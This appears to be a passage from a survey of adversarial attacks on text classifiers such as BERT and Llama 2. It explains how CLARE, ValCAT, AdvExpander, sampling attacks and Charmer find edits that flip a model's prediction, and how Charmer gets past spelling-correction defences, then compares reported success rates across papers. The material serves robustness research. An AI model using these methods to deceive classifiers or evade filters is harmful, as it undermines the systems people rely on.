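Li and colleagues use a masked language model for all three kinds of edit in their attack, CLARE. At each position, CLARE can mask the word, put a mask after it, or merge it with the next word by putting a single mask in place of both. One of their examples comes from a news report on the resignation of "the government's cybersecurity chief":

| Action | Masked text | Some of the candidates |
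|---|---|---|
| substitution | the government's ___ chief | security, surveillance, encryption |
| insertion | the government's cybersecurity ___ chief | technology, defense, program |
| merge | the government's ___ | chief, consultant, scientist |

Filling the last mask with "chief" amounts to a deletion, while "scientist" deletes one word and replaces the other.

Let $\tilde{x}$ be a masked text and $\tilde{x}_z$ the same text with token $z$ in place of the mask. The candidate set is

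$$Z = \{\, z : p_{\mathrm{MLM}}(z \mid \tilde{x}) > k \;\text{ and }\; \mathrm{sim}(x, \tilde{x}_z) > \ell \,\}.$$

CLARE uses $k = 0.005$ and $\ell = 0.7$, according to Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack*. Since the probabilities add up to 1, at most 199 tokens can pass the first test. The attack then works as follows:

1. For each action at each position, it queries the victim with every candidate and keeps the one that leaves the true label with the lowest probability.
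2. At each position, it compares the best substitution, insertion and merge in the same way and keeps one of them. This reduces the $3n$ possible actions to at most $n$.
3. It applies these actions in order, starting with the most damaging. It stops when the label changes or when it reaches a limit on the number of actions.

CLARE makes nearly all its queries before the first edit. A 46-word news item has 138 possible actions, so with 199 candidates for each, the attack would need about 27,000 queries. Most masks have far fewer plausible fillings, but CLARE still does much more testing in advance than TextFooler, which ranks the words first and looks for substitutes only as it reaches them. This testing lets CLARE rank actions by the effect of the actual edit, so a word that strongly affects the victim model's output but has no useful substitute would get a low rank.

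CLARE keeps the scores from the original text and doesn't check whether each edit helps. In the earlier example of "A dull and tedious film", where changing either adjective alone had almost no effect, CLARE would change "film" first and then both adjectives. It would find an adversarial example, but with one needless edit. The similarity test also looks at each edit alone, comparing the original with a text that contains only that edit, so several edits can each pass the test but together produce a text that would fail it.

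CLARE also can't produce every text, although Li and colleagues write that its three actions can convert any sequence into any other. It allows only one action per position, so it can insert "highly" into a gap but not "whom I interviewed". It inserts only after a word, so it can't add anything at the very beginning. It merges words only within noun phrases, a restriction Li and colleagues adopted to keep the output grammatical. In "The movie is really fantastic", CLARE could merge "The movie", but it couldn't delete "really".

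BAE, which Garg and Ramakrishnan published at about the same time, is even more restricted. It also fills masks with BERT, but according to Li and colleagues, it inserts words only beside a word it is already targeting. It therefore doesn't try inserting a word between two unimportant words, even if doing so would change the prediction.

PDBS, the attack by Liu, Yu and colleagues, keeps CLARE's actions and thresholds but changes the search. It runs a beam search and rescores every action after each edit, for every text in the beam. This fixes the outdated scores but multiplies the number of queries. PDBS also ranks edits by the gap between the probabilities of the true label and the most likely other label, rather than by the true label's probability alone. Suppose one edit leaves three labels at 45%, 28% and 27%, with the true label first, and another leaves them at 48%, 46% and 6%. CLARE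 would prefer the first edit because 45% is lower than 48%, but PDBS would prefer the second, which has almost changed the predicted label. With only two labels, both rules give the same order. Liu, Yu and colleagues report success rates up to 19.5% higher than those of earlier attacks.

### Writing several words at once

A masked language model like BERT puts one token in each mask, so the number of masks sets the length of an insertion. ValCAT, the attack by Deng and colleagues, instead uses T5, an encoder-decoder model trained to restore missing passages. The encoder reads the text on both sides of the gap, and the decoder generates the filling one token at a time until the filling is complete.

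ValCAT begins by ranking spans of one, two and three consecutive words. It replaces each span with a symbol for an unknown word and measures the effect on the victim's output, using the same importance score as TextFooler. A text of 20 words has $20 + 19 + 18 = 57$ such spans, so the ranking takes 57 queries. ValCAT then goes through the spans in order of importance:

1. T5 writes several fillings to replace the span and several more to insert in front of it. A replacement may be at most two words longer than the original span.
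2. ValCAT discards replacements that differ too much in meaning from the original span, as well as edits that break its limits on similarity or on the share of words changed.
3. It queries the victim with each remaining text. If any of them changes the label, it returns the one most similar to the original.
4. Otherwise it keeps the text that hurts the victim most, removes any overlapping spans from the ranking, and moves on to the next span.

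In one example, the victim model classified a report on Lucent Technologies' earnings as business news. ValCAT replaced "yesterday posted" with "recently reported" and inserted "IT" before "Technologies", which changed the label to science and technology. CLARE would have to replace "yesterday" and "posted" separately, and each substitute would have to fit next to the other original word.

ValCAT can shorten a text only by replacing a span with a shorter one, such as three words with one. Each replacement counts towards the limit on changed words as the length of the longer span minus the number of words that the two spans share in the same order. Changing "yesterday posted" to "recently reported" counts as two words, while changing "the film" to "the whole film" counts as one.

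Longer fillings make it easier for the language model to write natural phrases, but they can also change the meaning more. In another of Deng and colleagues' examples, "The air tasted like molten metal" became "The air tasted nothing like air". A successful attack took about 34 seconds on average, with T5 running on a data-centre graphics card.

Deng and colleagues call ValCAT the first variable-length attack, by which they mean that it edits spans instead of single words. AdvExpander, by Shao and colleagues, had already inserted whole phrases two years earlier. It can only insert, and it uses grammar to decide where.

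AdvExpander first parses each sentence and applies hand-written templates to find phrases it can safely expand. It considers adverb phrases, prepositional phrases, appositives and clauses as modifiers. A phrase that already has one type of modifier can't get another of the same type, which prevents results like "the man in white behind the door". AdvExpander tries some insertions on each phrase to see how vulnerable it is, then keeps the three most vulnerable phrases for short texts or five for film reviews.

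The modifiers come from a conditional variational autoencoder, a model that turns a list of random numbers into text. Shao and colleagues trained it on pairs of phrases and modifiers from a large news corpus. During an attack, its inputs are the phrase, the desired type of modifier and a list of numbers $z$, and changing $z$ can change the modifier. A small additional network learns which values of $z$ are likely to fool the victim. Its reward grows as the victim's probability for the true label falls, and it receives a penalty when $z$ strays from the values used in the autoencoder's training. The autoencoder stays fixed because retraining it to fool the victim could easily make its English worse.

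A beam search combines the insertions, keeping up to five texts after each one. If several texts change the label, the attack returns the one that is most predictable under GPT-2. Shao and colleagues state that the attack needs at most 240 queries for a short text, based on three insertions with 80 attempts each. That figure appears to exclude the initial tests of each phrase and to include only 80 attempts per insertion, rather than 80 for each of the five texts in the beam.

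If two questions are paraphrases, adding a detail to only one of them could make the label "paraphrase" wrong. AdvExpander therefore inserts the same modifier in both, so that "most people" becomes "most people whom I interviewed" in each question. If the questions differ in meaning, it can edit either one by itself. BERT correctly classified two questions about sending mass emails as different in meaning, but classified them as paraphrases after AdvExpander added "despite higher fees" to the end of one.

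Shao and colleagues tested the attack on IMDB reviews, pairs of questions from Quora, and SNLI, where the model decides how two statements relate. The table shows BERT's accuracy after each attack. A combined attack succeeds if either of its parts does.

| Dataset | No attack | AdvExpander | TextFooler | AdvExpander or TextFooler | BERT-Attack or TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 90.7% | 27.2% | 4.4% | 0.4% | 2.3% |
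| Quora pairs | 91.3% | 44.2% | 38.1% | 23.8% | 32.8% |
| IMDB | 92.0% | 16.4% | 14.3% | 8.6% | 10.5% |

AdvExpander is weaker than TextFooler, partly because it leaves a text unchanged if it finds no suitable phrase to expand. Without those texts, BERT's accuracy on SNLI falls to 6.2%. Any second attack will succeed on some texts where the first failed, but adding AdvExpander to TextFooler helped more than adding another substitution attack (last two columns). So inserting modifiers seems to expose different mistakes than substitution does.

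Results for a network trained to resist word substitutions support the same conclusion. On IMDB, that network kept 10.0% accuracy against TextFooler, while an ordinary convolutional network kept 0.4%. Against AdvExpander, the ordinary network did better, keeping 10.9% accuracy compared with 6.6% for the specially trained one.

The successful examples against BERT on SNLI averaged 36.8 words, up from 23.8 in the originals. To check whether length alone might explain the errors, Shao and colleagues tested BERT on ordinary examples longer than 36.8 words and found it was 89.9% accurate. This result makes length alone an unlikely cause, but it doesn't show how much the search for harmful modifiers contributes. They mention that picking $z$ at random already worked well, so BERT may be vulnerable to many ordinary modifiers.

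Crowd workers gave the expected label to 80.0% of AdvExpander's question pairs, compared with 71.5% of TextFooler's and 85.0% of the originals. On IMDB, the figures were 84.5% for AdvExpander and 84.0% for TextFooler. The workers rated AdvExpander's questions slightly less grammatical than TextFooler's, 2.39 against 2.45 on a three-point scale.

### Accepting edits at random

The attacks described so far always take the edit that looks best at the moment, or the few best. Sampling attacks instead propose a random edit and accept or reject it partly at random. One of them appeared earlier in a version that only substitutes words. The two described here also insert and delete words, so they can later remove a word they inserted.

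Zhang and colleagues based their attack on the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method for drawing samples from a complicated distribution. The attacker first defines a target $\pi(x)$, which gives higher values to better adversarial texts. If the current text is $x$ and the attack proposes $x'$, it accepts with probability

$$A(x \to x') = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{\pi(x')\, q(x \mid x')}{\pi(x)\, q(x' \mid x)}\right\},$$

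where $q(x' \mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $x'$ from $x$, and $q(x \mid x')$ is the probability of proposing the reverse step. Otherwise the attack keeps $x$ and proposes something else. Only the ratio of the two target values matters, so the attacker never has to add up $\pi$ over all possible texts.

The reverse step is there because the attack is less likely to propose a particular insertion than the deletion that undoes it. Take "The movie is fantastic" and "The movie is really fantastic", and suppose both have the same target value. At the gap before "fantastic", the attack proposes an insertion one time in three and picks one of 30 words at random, so it proposes "really" with probability $\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{30} = \frac{1}{90}$. In the longer text, it proposes deleting "really" with probability $\frac{1}{3}$, because a deletion involves no choice of word.

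If the attack accepted every proposal, it would leave the longer text 30 times as readily as it entered it. It would end up spending 30 times as long on the shorter text, although the two are equally good. The formula corrects this by always accepting the insertion and accepting the deletion with probability $\frac{1}{30}$. Traffic in the two directions is then equal:

$$\pi(x)\, q(x' \mid x)\, A(x \to x') = \pi(x')\, q(x \mid x')\, A(x' \to x).$$

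When this holds for every pair of texts, the attack in the long run spends time on each text in proportion to that text's target value.

Zhang and colleagues define a target distribution, $\pi(x) \propto \mathrm{LM}(x) \cdot p_f(\tilde{y} \mid x)$, that multiplies a language model's probability for the text by the victim's probability for a wrong label $\tilde{y}$. Their attack moves through the text word by word, returning to the start after the last one. At each word, it chooses at random whether to substitute, insert or delete, with preset probabilities. For substitutions and insertions, it uses two language models, one reading forwards and the other backwards, to pick the 30 words that fit best. It then queries the victim with each of the 30 resulting texts and draws one with probability proportional to its target value.

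For insertions, this draw simplifies the acceptance formula. Let $p_i$ and $p_d$ be the preset probabilities of insertion and deletion, and let $x_w$ be the text with candidate $w$ inserted. The chosen word cancels out, which leaves

$$A = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{p_d}{p_i} \cdot \frac{\sum_w \pi(x_w)}{\pi(x)}\right\}.$$

The draw determines which word to insert, and the acceptance step determines only whether to insert anything at that point. A gap with several good candidates is more likely to get a word than a gap with only one.

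This target probably favours short texts. A language model computes a text's probability by multiplying one factor per word, so an extra word usually lowers it. Zhang and colleagues mention that some outputs are incomplete sentences, though they attribute this to the attack stopping as soon as the label changes.

On SNLI, the attack succeeded on 86.6% of texts with an average of 682 queries, while a genetic algorithm that only substitutes words succeeded on 76.8% with an average of 972. The attack's texts were also more fluent, with a perplexity of 359 compared with 834 for the genetic algorithm. On IMDB, the two methods did equally well with almost the same number of queries. The attack accepted 17.9% of its proposals on IMDB and 9.7% on SNLI.

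Three volunteers judged 40 of the altered IMDB reviews, and 99.2% counted as real adversarial examples. For IMDB, Zhang and colleagues had barred edits to negations and sentiment words. On SNLI, where the target does not reward staying close to the original meaning, the attack changed "a male has a device near his mouth" to "a man has a device near his car". *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (2024) also objects that the attack makes texts more fluent but has no way to limit how many words it changes.

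Fraud's Bargain Attack, by Ni and colleagues, puts similarity into the target. With $K$ labels and $p_f(y \mid x')$ as the victim's probability for the true label, the target is proportional to

$$\min\left\{1 - p_f(y \mid x'),\; 1 - \tfrac{1}{K}\right\} + \lambda\, \mathrm{sim}(x', x),$$

where $x$ is the original text and $\lambda$ sets the weight of similarity. The cap matters once the attack has succeeded. With two labels, pushing the true label below 50% earns no further credit, so from then on the attack can improve its target only by moving closer to the original.

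Each proposal has three random choices:

1. The attack draws the type of edit with preset probabilities.
2. It draws a position, favouring words whose deletion most lowers the victim's score for the true label.
3. For an insertion, it draws a word from a masked language model, giving extra weight to the model's top $k$ suggestions. For a substitution, it also considers the $k$ nearest words in an embedding space. For a removal, it goes ahead with probability $1/k$ and otherwise leaves the text alone.

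The $1/k$ brings removals into line with insertions. Suppose that $k$ is 50, that $\lambda$ is 1, that there are two labels and that each type of edit has probability $\frac{1}{3}$. An insertion lowers the true label's probability from 80% to 55% and the similarity from 1 to 0.93. The target rises from $0.20 + 1 = 1.20$ to $0.45 + 0.93 = 1.38$, a ratio of 1.15. Say the attack had a 25% chance of choosing that position and a 4% chance of choosing that word, and would have a 20% chance of choosing the new word's position for a removal. The acceptance probability is then

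$$1.15 \times \frac{\frac{1}{3} \times 0.20 \times \frac{1}{50}}{\frac{1}{3} \times 0.25 \times 0.04} = 1.15 \times 0.4 = 0.46.$$

Without the $1/k$, the fraction would be 20 instead of 0.4. The attack would always accept the insertion and would accept its removal only about 4% of the time. So removals would be uncommon with or without the $1/k$, but including it saves queries because the attack drops most removals before testing them. With these settings, the attack goes through with a removal only once in 150 proposals on average, so most of the edits it tries are insertions and substitutions.

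The position scores account for most of the queries. They take one query per word, and the attack also needs them for each proposed text to calculate the probability of the reverse step. For a 46-word news item, that comes to nearly 50 queries per proposal.

Ni and colleagues prove that their proposals can turn any text into any other, by inserting all the words of the new text and then removing the old ones. They call this property aperiodicity, although the usual name is irreducibility. It guarantees that the attack can undo a bad edit, but the proof doesn't cover how long this takes.

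Ni and colleagues compared the attack with a version that makes the same random edits but has no acceptance step. The table gives success rates against classifiers from the BERT family. CLARE has its own column because it also inserts and merges.

| Dataset | Random edits, no acceptance step | CLARE | Best substitution attack | Fraud's Bargain Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 21.4% | 71.3% | 76.8% | 81.9% |
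| Emotion (short messages) | 44.9% | 99.1% | 94.8% | 99.2% |
| SST-2 | 52.4% | 94.8% | 96.6% | 99.3% |
| IMDB | 79.1% | 95.1% | 100% | 100% |

On AG News, the acceptance step almost quadrupled the success rate and reduced the share of words changed from 17.2% to 11.0%. The attack's lead over other attacks is small except on AG News. CLARE may have been at a disadvantage there, since it changed 14.2% of the words in this comparison but only 6.1% in its own paper, with a different victim model.

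An attacker uses sampling only to search. Fraud's Bargain Attack runs for a fixed number of steps and returns the successful text with the fewest changes, so it matters little whether it visits each text exactly as often as the target distribution specifies. The correction for reverse steps is still useful, because without it the attack would drift towards whichever kind of edit is easiest to propose.

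### Turning every character edit into a substitution

With its empty symbols around the characters, Charmer, the attack by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, turns every edit into a substitution. The word "film" has nine slots, written here with a dot for the empty symbol:

| Edit | Slots | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | · f · i · l · m · | film |
| substitution: slot 8 becomes "l" | · f · i · l · l · | fill |
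| insertion: slot 9 becomes "s" | · f · i · l · m s | films |
| insertion: slot 5 becomes a space | · f · i (space) l · m · | fi lm |
| deletion: slot 6 becomes empty | · f · i · · · m · | fim |

With the 26 letters and the empty symbol, there are $9 \times 27 = 243$ ways to rewrite one slot, which produce 230 different new strings. Nine of the other 13 rewrites leave the string unchanged, and four duplicate the result of another rewrite. For example, writing "f" in slot 1 or slot 3 gives "ffilm".

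A sentence has too many slots to try everything, so Charmer narrows them down before each edit:

1. It puts a space in each slot in turn, or empties the slot if it already holds a space, and queries the victim.
2. It keeps the 20 slots where this test did the most damage. The measure is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the true label, which becomes positive when the label changes.
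3. It tries every character and the empty symbol in those 20 slots and keeps the text that does the most damage.
4. If the label hasn't changed, it starts again from the new text. The limit is 10 edits, or 20 for news articles.

Sentences in SST-2 have about 214 slots on average. With an alphabet of 70 characters, trying every option in every slot would take about 15,200 queries per edit, whereas the two-stage search takes $214 + 20 \times 71 = 1{,}634$. A faster version that keeps only the best slot takes 285. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried keeping different numbers of slots and found little improvement above 20. Choosing the slots at random did much worse.

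An alphabet is much smaller than a vocabulary, so Charmer can test the slots again after every edit and doesn't need a language model to suggest candidates.

The table compares Charmer and TextFooler as attacks on BERT. Each input in MNLI, QNLI and RTE is a pair of texts, and the attacks edited only one of them.

| Dataset | Charmer's success rate | Characters edited | TextFooler's success rate | Characters edited |
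|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 98.5% | 3.7 | 79.0% | 53.2 |
| MNLI | 100% | 1.1 | 92.3% | 9.8 |
| QNLI | 97.7% | 1.9 | 80.6% | 23.4 |
| RTE | 97.0% | 1.6 | 79.6% | 7.4 |
| SST-2 | 100% | 1.5 | 95.2% | 17.2 |

Counting character edits favors Charmer over attacks that replace whole words, since replacing one word can take several character edits. Still, Charmer changed BERT's answer with a single-character edit for 64% of the SST-2 sentences that BERT had classified correctly. This is probably partly because BERT's input is split into word pieces. A misspelling can break a familiar word into several pieces that rarely occur together, so a small edit can change the input a lot.

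An earlier attack by Pruthi and colleagues looks for the best character edit without narrowing down the positions. On AG News, it succeeded on 90.0% of articles and took 49 seconds per article, compared with 98.5% and 9 seconds for Charmer. The fast version of Charmer succeeded on 95.9% and took 3 seconds.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran only the fast version of Charmer against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, because each query to it takes longer. They also masked each token first and tested slots only inside the most important ones. The attack succeeded on 95.5% of SST-2 sentences, 93.5% of QNLI pairs and 97.1% of RTE pairs. The highest success rates among five other attacks were 85.8%, 64.0% and 90.8%, respectively. The QNLI result is slightly below the paper's claim that Charmer exceeds 95% on every benchmark.

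The freedom to insert any character anywhere matters most when a defence tries to correct the spelling before the text reaches the victim model. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested two such defences, a typo corrector and a method that maps similar spellings to the same code. The creators of both had assumed that attackers would leave the first and last letters of a word alone, skip words of fewer than four characters, edit each word only once and use only lowercase English letters. Under these rules, Charmer succeeded on 70.3% of SST-2 sentences against the typo corrector and 1.0% against the code-based method. When Charmer could also use other characters but still had to follow the other rules, the rates rose to 99.2% and 98.1%, and without any of the rules it succeeded every time.

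## How much does changing the length gain over substitution?

In the cleanest published test, an attack that could insert and merge words as well as substitute them succeeded on 79.1% of news items, compared with 66.7% when it could only substitute. Most other evidence suggests a smaller gain. Nearly all of it comes from papers published from 2020 to 2022, and the attacked models are mainly BERT classifiers with about 110 million parameters, fine-tuned for a single task.

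### What the papers report

VL-Attack, the white-box attack by Guo and colleagues, did best on IMDB, where it cut the victim's accuracy from 90.4% to 3.5% by changing 1.3% of the tokens. HotFlip, which here only substituted words, left accuracy at 8.2% and changed 2.7% of the tokens, while BERT-Attack left it at 11.4% and changed 4.4%. The table shows accuracy under attack on the other three datasets, with the share of tokens changed in brackets.

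| Dataset | No attack | VL-Attack | HotFlip | BERT-Attack | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 96.8% | 4.8% (3.7%) | 9.2% (12.3%) | 5.1% (4.1%) | 6.6% (12.8%) |
| SNLI | 90.0% | 4.8% (9.5%) | 6.3% (11.0%) | 11.8% (10.9%) | 12.4% (26.0%) |
| MNLI | 85.1% | 5.3% (7.3%) | 8.0% (9.4%) | 9.9% (8.4%) | 17.5% (20.9%) |

VL-Attack comes first in every row, but on Yelp its lead over BERT-Attack is only three reviews in a thousand.

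The last two columns are a poor test of length changes. BERT-Attack and TextFooler are score-based, so VL-Attack has the advantage of gradients. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, gradients helped more than insertions and deletions did. Guo and colleagues also copied both columns from *BERT-ATTACK* (2020), where the victims were different BERT models. The Yelp model there had 95.6% accuracy before the attack, instead of 96.8%.

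On SNLI and MNLI, the classifier decides whether one statement (the premise) supports or contradicts another (the hypothesis). *BERT-ATTACK* reports separate results for attacks on the premise and on the hypothesis, and the figures in Guo and colleagues' table match the averages of the two. When TextFooler edited only SNLI hypotheses, it left 4.0% accuracy, lower than VL-Attack's 4.8%. In the two MNLI examples in Guo and colleagues' paper, VL-Attack edits the hypothesis in one and the premise in the other. If VL-Attack could choose whichever statement was easier to attack each time, comparing it with an average overstates its advantage.

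HotFlip is a fairer comparison because it also uses gradients, and Guo and colleagues ran it themselves. Accuracy under VL-Attack was lower than under HotFlip by 4.7 percentage points on IMDB, 4.4 on Yelp, 2.7 on MNLI and 1.5 on SNLI. But the two attacks differ in more than length, since HotFlip edits words while VL-Attack edits word pieces, and they probably choose candidates differently too. On Yelp, HotFlip did worse than BERT-Attack and changed three times as many tokens. BERT-Attack also keeps the length fixed and doesn't use gradients, so something other than fixed length must have held HotFlip back there.

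Changing the length also seems to help only if the attack chooses its edits well. With random deletions, VL-Attack did barely better than HotFlip on IMDB and changed about twice as many tokens.

Guo and colleagues also attacked a German-to-English translation model, giving each attack exactly three edits per sentence. The model predicts the length of its translation before generating it, so it should be especially sensitive to changes in length. HotFlip, which only makes substitutions, lowered the model's BLEU score from 31.7 to 21.0. VL-Attack, which can also change the length, lowered it to 19.5, so substitution alone was enough to cause most of the drop.

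Li and colleagues provide a better comparison in their paper on the CLARE attack, because they ran all the attacks themselves against the same victim models. All the attacks are score-based, and their outputs had to pass the same type of similarity filter. The table shows success rates on texts of at most 100 words.

| Dataset | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | CLARE | CLARE's lead over the better of the two |
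|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 56.1% | 63.4% | 79.1% | 15.7 |
| SST-2 | 89.8% | 87.8% | 97.8% | 8.0 |
| QNLI | 57.8% | 76.7% | 83.8% | 7.1 |
| MNLI | 59.8% | 82.7% | 88.1% | 5.4 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 56.2% | 60.7% | 65.8% | 5.1 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 24.5% | 29.7% | 34.8% | 5.1 |
| Quora pairs | 16.2% | 24.2% | 27.7% | 3.5 |
| Yelp | 77.0% | 71.8% | 79.7% | 2.7 |

CLARE wins on all eight datasets, typically by about five points. Its largest lead, on AG News, is twice the next largest.

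ValCAT, which replaces and inserts spans of several words, has larger leads. For tasks with two texts, Deng and colleagues attacked each text separately.

| Dataset | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | ValCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 52.5% | 49.7% | 62.6% |
| Yelp | 71.8% | 79.5% | 93.1% |
| IMDB | 68.1% | 80.7% | 86.5% |
| SNLI, premise | 53.6% | 61.2% | 88.2% |
| SNLI, hypothesis | 74.0% | 77.2% | 89.2% |
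| MNLI, premise | 65.1% | 72.9% | 91.2% |
| MNLI, hypothesis | 74.1% | 78.6% | 97.0% |
| QNLI, question | 54.4% | 63.8% | 79.2% |
| QNLI, sentence | 61.9% | 72.6% | 92.9% |

ValCAT changed a smaller share of the words than BERT-Attack on Yelp (11.6% compared with 14.1%), but a larger share on SNLI hypotheses (22.9% compared with 19.3%).

### One attack with different edits

These comparisons change several things at once, including where the candidates come from, how the search works and which edits it may make. An ablation, which removes one part of a method and leaves the rest alone, can isolate the effect of the edits. Li and colleagues ran one on 1,000 AG News items:

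| Edits allowed | Success rate | Tokens changed | Similarity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| substitution only | 66.7% | 7.7% | 0.72 | 85.6 |
| insertion only | 68.1% | 7.2% | 0.74 | 93.1 |
| merging only | 47.2% | 6.2% | 0.79 | 95.3 |
| all three | 79.1% | 6.1% | 0.76 | 86.0 |

Adding insertion and merging to substitution raised the success rate by 12.4 points and reduced the number of tokens changed. Insertion alone and substitution alone differed by only 1.4 points, which could easily be chance on 1,000 texts. Merging alone did worse, partly because CLARE merges words only within noun phrases.

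If the three kinds of edit failed independently, an attacker who tried them in turn would succeed on about 94% of the texts. CLARE instead mixes them in a single attack, but its 79.1% success rate is so far below 94% that many texts probably resist all three.

The ablation also helps explain CLARE's lead over BERT-Attack, which succeeded on 63.4% of the same items. Substitution-only CLARE makes the same kind of edit as BERT-Attack, so its 3.3-point advantage must come from other differences. Li and colleagues think the main one is that CLARE considers the actual candidates when deciding which positions to edit. The other 12.4 points of the lead come from insertion and merging.

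The 12.4-point gain on AG News may not carry over to other tasks, because CLARE's lead was largest on that dataset. On the other seven datasets, its whole lead over BERT-Attack was 3.5 to 10.0 points. If part of that lead again came from the search, length changes gained less there than on AG News.

News topic classifiers may be unusually easy to attack by insertion. Li and colleagues suspect that these classifiers rely heavily on a few characteristic nouns. About 48% of CLARE's insertions on AG News went into noun phrases, and 64% of its substitutions replaced nouns. In one example, CLARE inserted "Apple" into a retail company's name to get "Federated Department Apple Stores", which changed the victim model's label from business to science and technology. A single added noun may have less effect on a classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative.

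Deng and colleagues ran a similar ablation of ValCAT on Yelp:

| Edits allowed | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| replace one word with a span | 87.9% | 12.0% | 340 |
| replace two words with a span | 86.1% | 13.3% | 325 |
| replace three words with a span | 80.7% | 16.0% | 266 |
| replace one or two words | 91.7% | 12.6% | 431 |
| replace one, two or three words | 90.8% | 13.4% | 490 |
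| insertion only | 86.4% | 14.4% | 799 |
| everything | 93.1% | 11.6% | 673 |
| BERT-Attack, for comparison | 79.5% | 14.1% | 449 |

Even the first version can replace one word with up to three, so the table doesn't show how well ValCAT would do at a fixed length. That version beats BERT-Attack by 8.4 points, but it also gets its candidates from T5 instead of BERT, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from changing the length.

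In the table, adding insertion to an attack that can already change the length by replacing spans raises the success rate from 90.8% to 93.1% and the average number of queries from 490 to 673. Insertion takes many queries because the attack tries many additions that don't help, and an attack that only inserts needs more queries than any other version. Allowing three-word spans as well as shorter ones slightly lowers the success rate. Deng and colleagues suggest that such large edits use up the limit on changed words too quickly.

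Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the full attack makes about 50% more queries than BERT-Attack, but they point out that the simplest version beats BERT-Attack on every measure, including the number of queries. The simplest version's lead therefore doesn't depend on extra queries, although it may still depend on T5.

Length changes also don't seem to explain why these attacks produce more fluent text. Every version of ValCAT had a perplexity between 77 and 87, compared with 163 for BERT-Attack, so the improvement probably comes from T5. For CLARE, perplexity was almost the same with all three edits as with substitution alone.

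### Candidates and search matter as much

In another part of their ablation, Li and colleagues kept all three edits but removed the rule that a candidate must be likely according to the masked language model. The attack drew 200 random tokens for each blank and discarded only those that failed the similarity test. Its success rate rose from 79.1% to 95.7%, a gain of 16.6 points. Removing this rule raised the success rate more than adding insertion and merging did.

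However, the texts got much worse. Perplexity almost doubled to 162.8, the similarity score fell from 0.76 to 0.61, and the average number of new grammatical errors rose from 0.17 to 0.71. When the similarity test was removed instead, the success rate rose by only 3.3 points, to 82.4%.

The choice of language model affects how many edits the attack needs. CLARE normally uses a small version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Using BERT instead hardly changed the success rate (78.4%), but the share of tokens changed rose from 6.1% to 8.3%, slightly above BERT-Attack's 7.9%, and the similarity score fell to 0.71, the same as BERT-Attack's. So CLARE changes fewer tokens and preserves more similarity at least partly because it uses a better language model. The comparison slightly disadvantages CLARE, though, because it succeeds on more texts than BERT-Attack, and the additional ones may need more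 changes.

PDBS combines CLARE's edits with a beam search. It is a good test of the search method because Liu and colleagues used the same victim models and test texts. Their beam held ten texts at a time.

| Dataset | CLARE | PDBS | Tokens changed by CLARE | Tokens changed by PDBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 79.7% | 99.2% | 10.3% | 4.9% |
| AG News | 79.1% | 87.7% | 6.1% | 6.0% |
| MNLI | 88.1% | 98.3% | 7.5% | 4.5% |
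| QNLI | 83.8% | 92.6% | 11.8% | 8.3% |

On Yelp, the better search gained 19.5 points, while CLARE's full set of edits put it only 2.7 points ahead of TextFooler. The better search needs many more queries than CLARE's, but CLARE's ablation doesn't hold the number of queries equal either. With all three edits, CLARE fills about three masks at each position instead of one. A substitution-only attack could use the same number of queries for a wider search, but none of these papers tests how much of the gap that would close.

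The limit on the number of edits can matter more than the type of edit. In one variant of PDBS, Liu and colleagues ranked edits only by the probability of the true label, as CLARE does. On AG News, this variant succeeded on 72.1% of texts with a limit of 10 edits and on 88.1% with a limit of 20. The share of changed tokens rose from 4.2% to 7.8%.

### Why scores don't carry over between papers

BERT-Attack left 5.1% accuracy on Yelp in the paper that introduced it, but 20.2% when Deng and colleagues ran it again. The differences are similar for TextFooler, for which two other papers provide useful checks. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, reran several substitution attacks with the TextAttack library. *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (2022)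 also reran TextFooler. Here are the success rates of the same two attacks in five papers:

| Paper | BERT-Attack, Yelp | BERT-Attack, AG News | TextFooler, Yelp | TextFooler, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BERT-ATTACK* | 94.7% | 88.7% | 93.1% | 86.7% |
| Hauser and colleagues | 93.5% | 79.4% | 90.5% | 85.0% |
| *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* | – | – | 92.8% | 84.2% |
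| Deng and colleagues | 79.5% | 49.7% | 71.8% | 52.5% |
| Li and colleagues | 71.8% | 63.4% | 77.0% | 56.1% |

The highest and lowest figures for BERT-Attack on AG News differ by 39 points, about three times the gain from length changes in CLARE's ablation. Substitution attacks look weakest in the two papers that present variable-length attacks. In the other three papers, TextFooler's success rate on AG News is higher than the 79.1% that Li and colleagues report for CLARE.

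The studies used different rules, so this doesn't make TextFooler the stronger attack. Li and colleagues gave every attack a filter that compares 15-word stretches of the original and altered texts. Deng and colleagues set a minimum similarity score and a maximum share of words changed. BERT-Attack's usual settings are far looser, requiring a similarity score of only 0.2 and allowing changes to 40% of the words. When Hauser and colleagues also required each new word to be reasonably close to the old one in an embedding space, BERT-Attack's success rate fell from 93.5% to 49.5% on Yelp and from 79.4% to 20.7% on AG News.

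Less visible choices also affect the results. Li and colleagues kept the punctuation in their texts because they found that removing it, as TextFooler's preprocessing does, made the victim model easier to fool. Hauser and colleagues used only Yelp reviews shorter than 80 words, whereas *BERT-ATTACK* reports an average length of 157.

Applying one similarity threshold to every attack is better than using each paper's own, but it may favour insertions. An insertion leaves every original word in place, so it may lower the similarity score less than a substitution does. In CLARE's ablation, the insertion-only version scored 0.74 and the substitution-only version 0.72. In ValCAT's, insertions scored 0.953 and replacements of a single word 0.933. These differences are small, but they suggest that a shared threshold rejects fewer insertions than substitutions. Part of the measured gain could therefore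 come from the similarity score falling too little when words are added.

### Tests by other researchers

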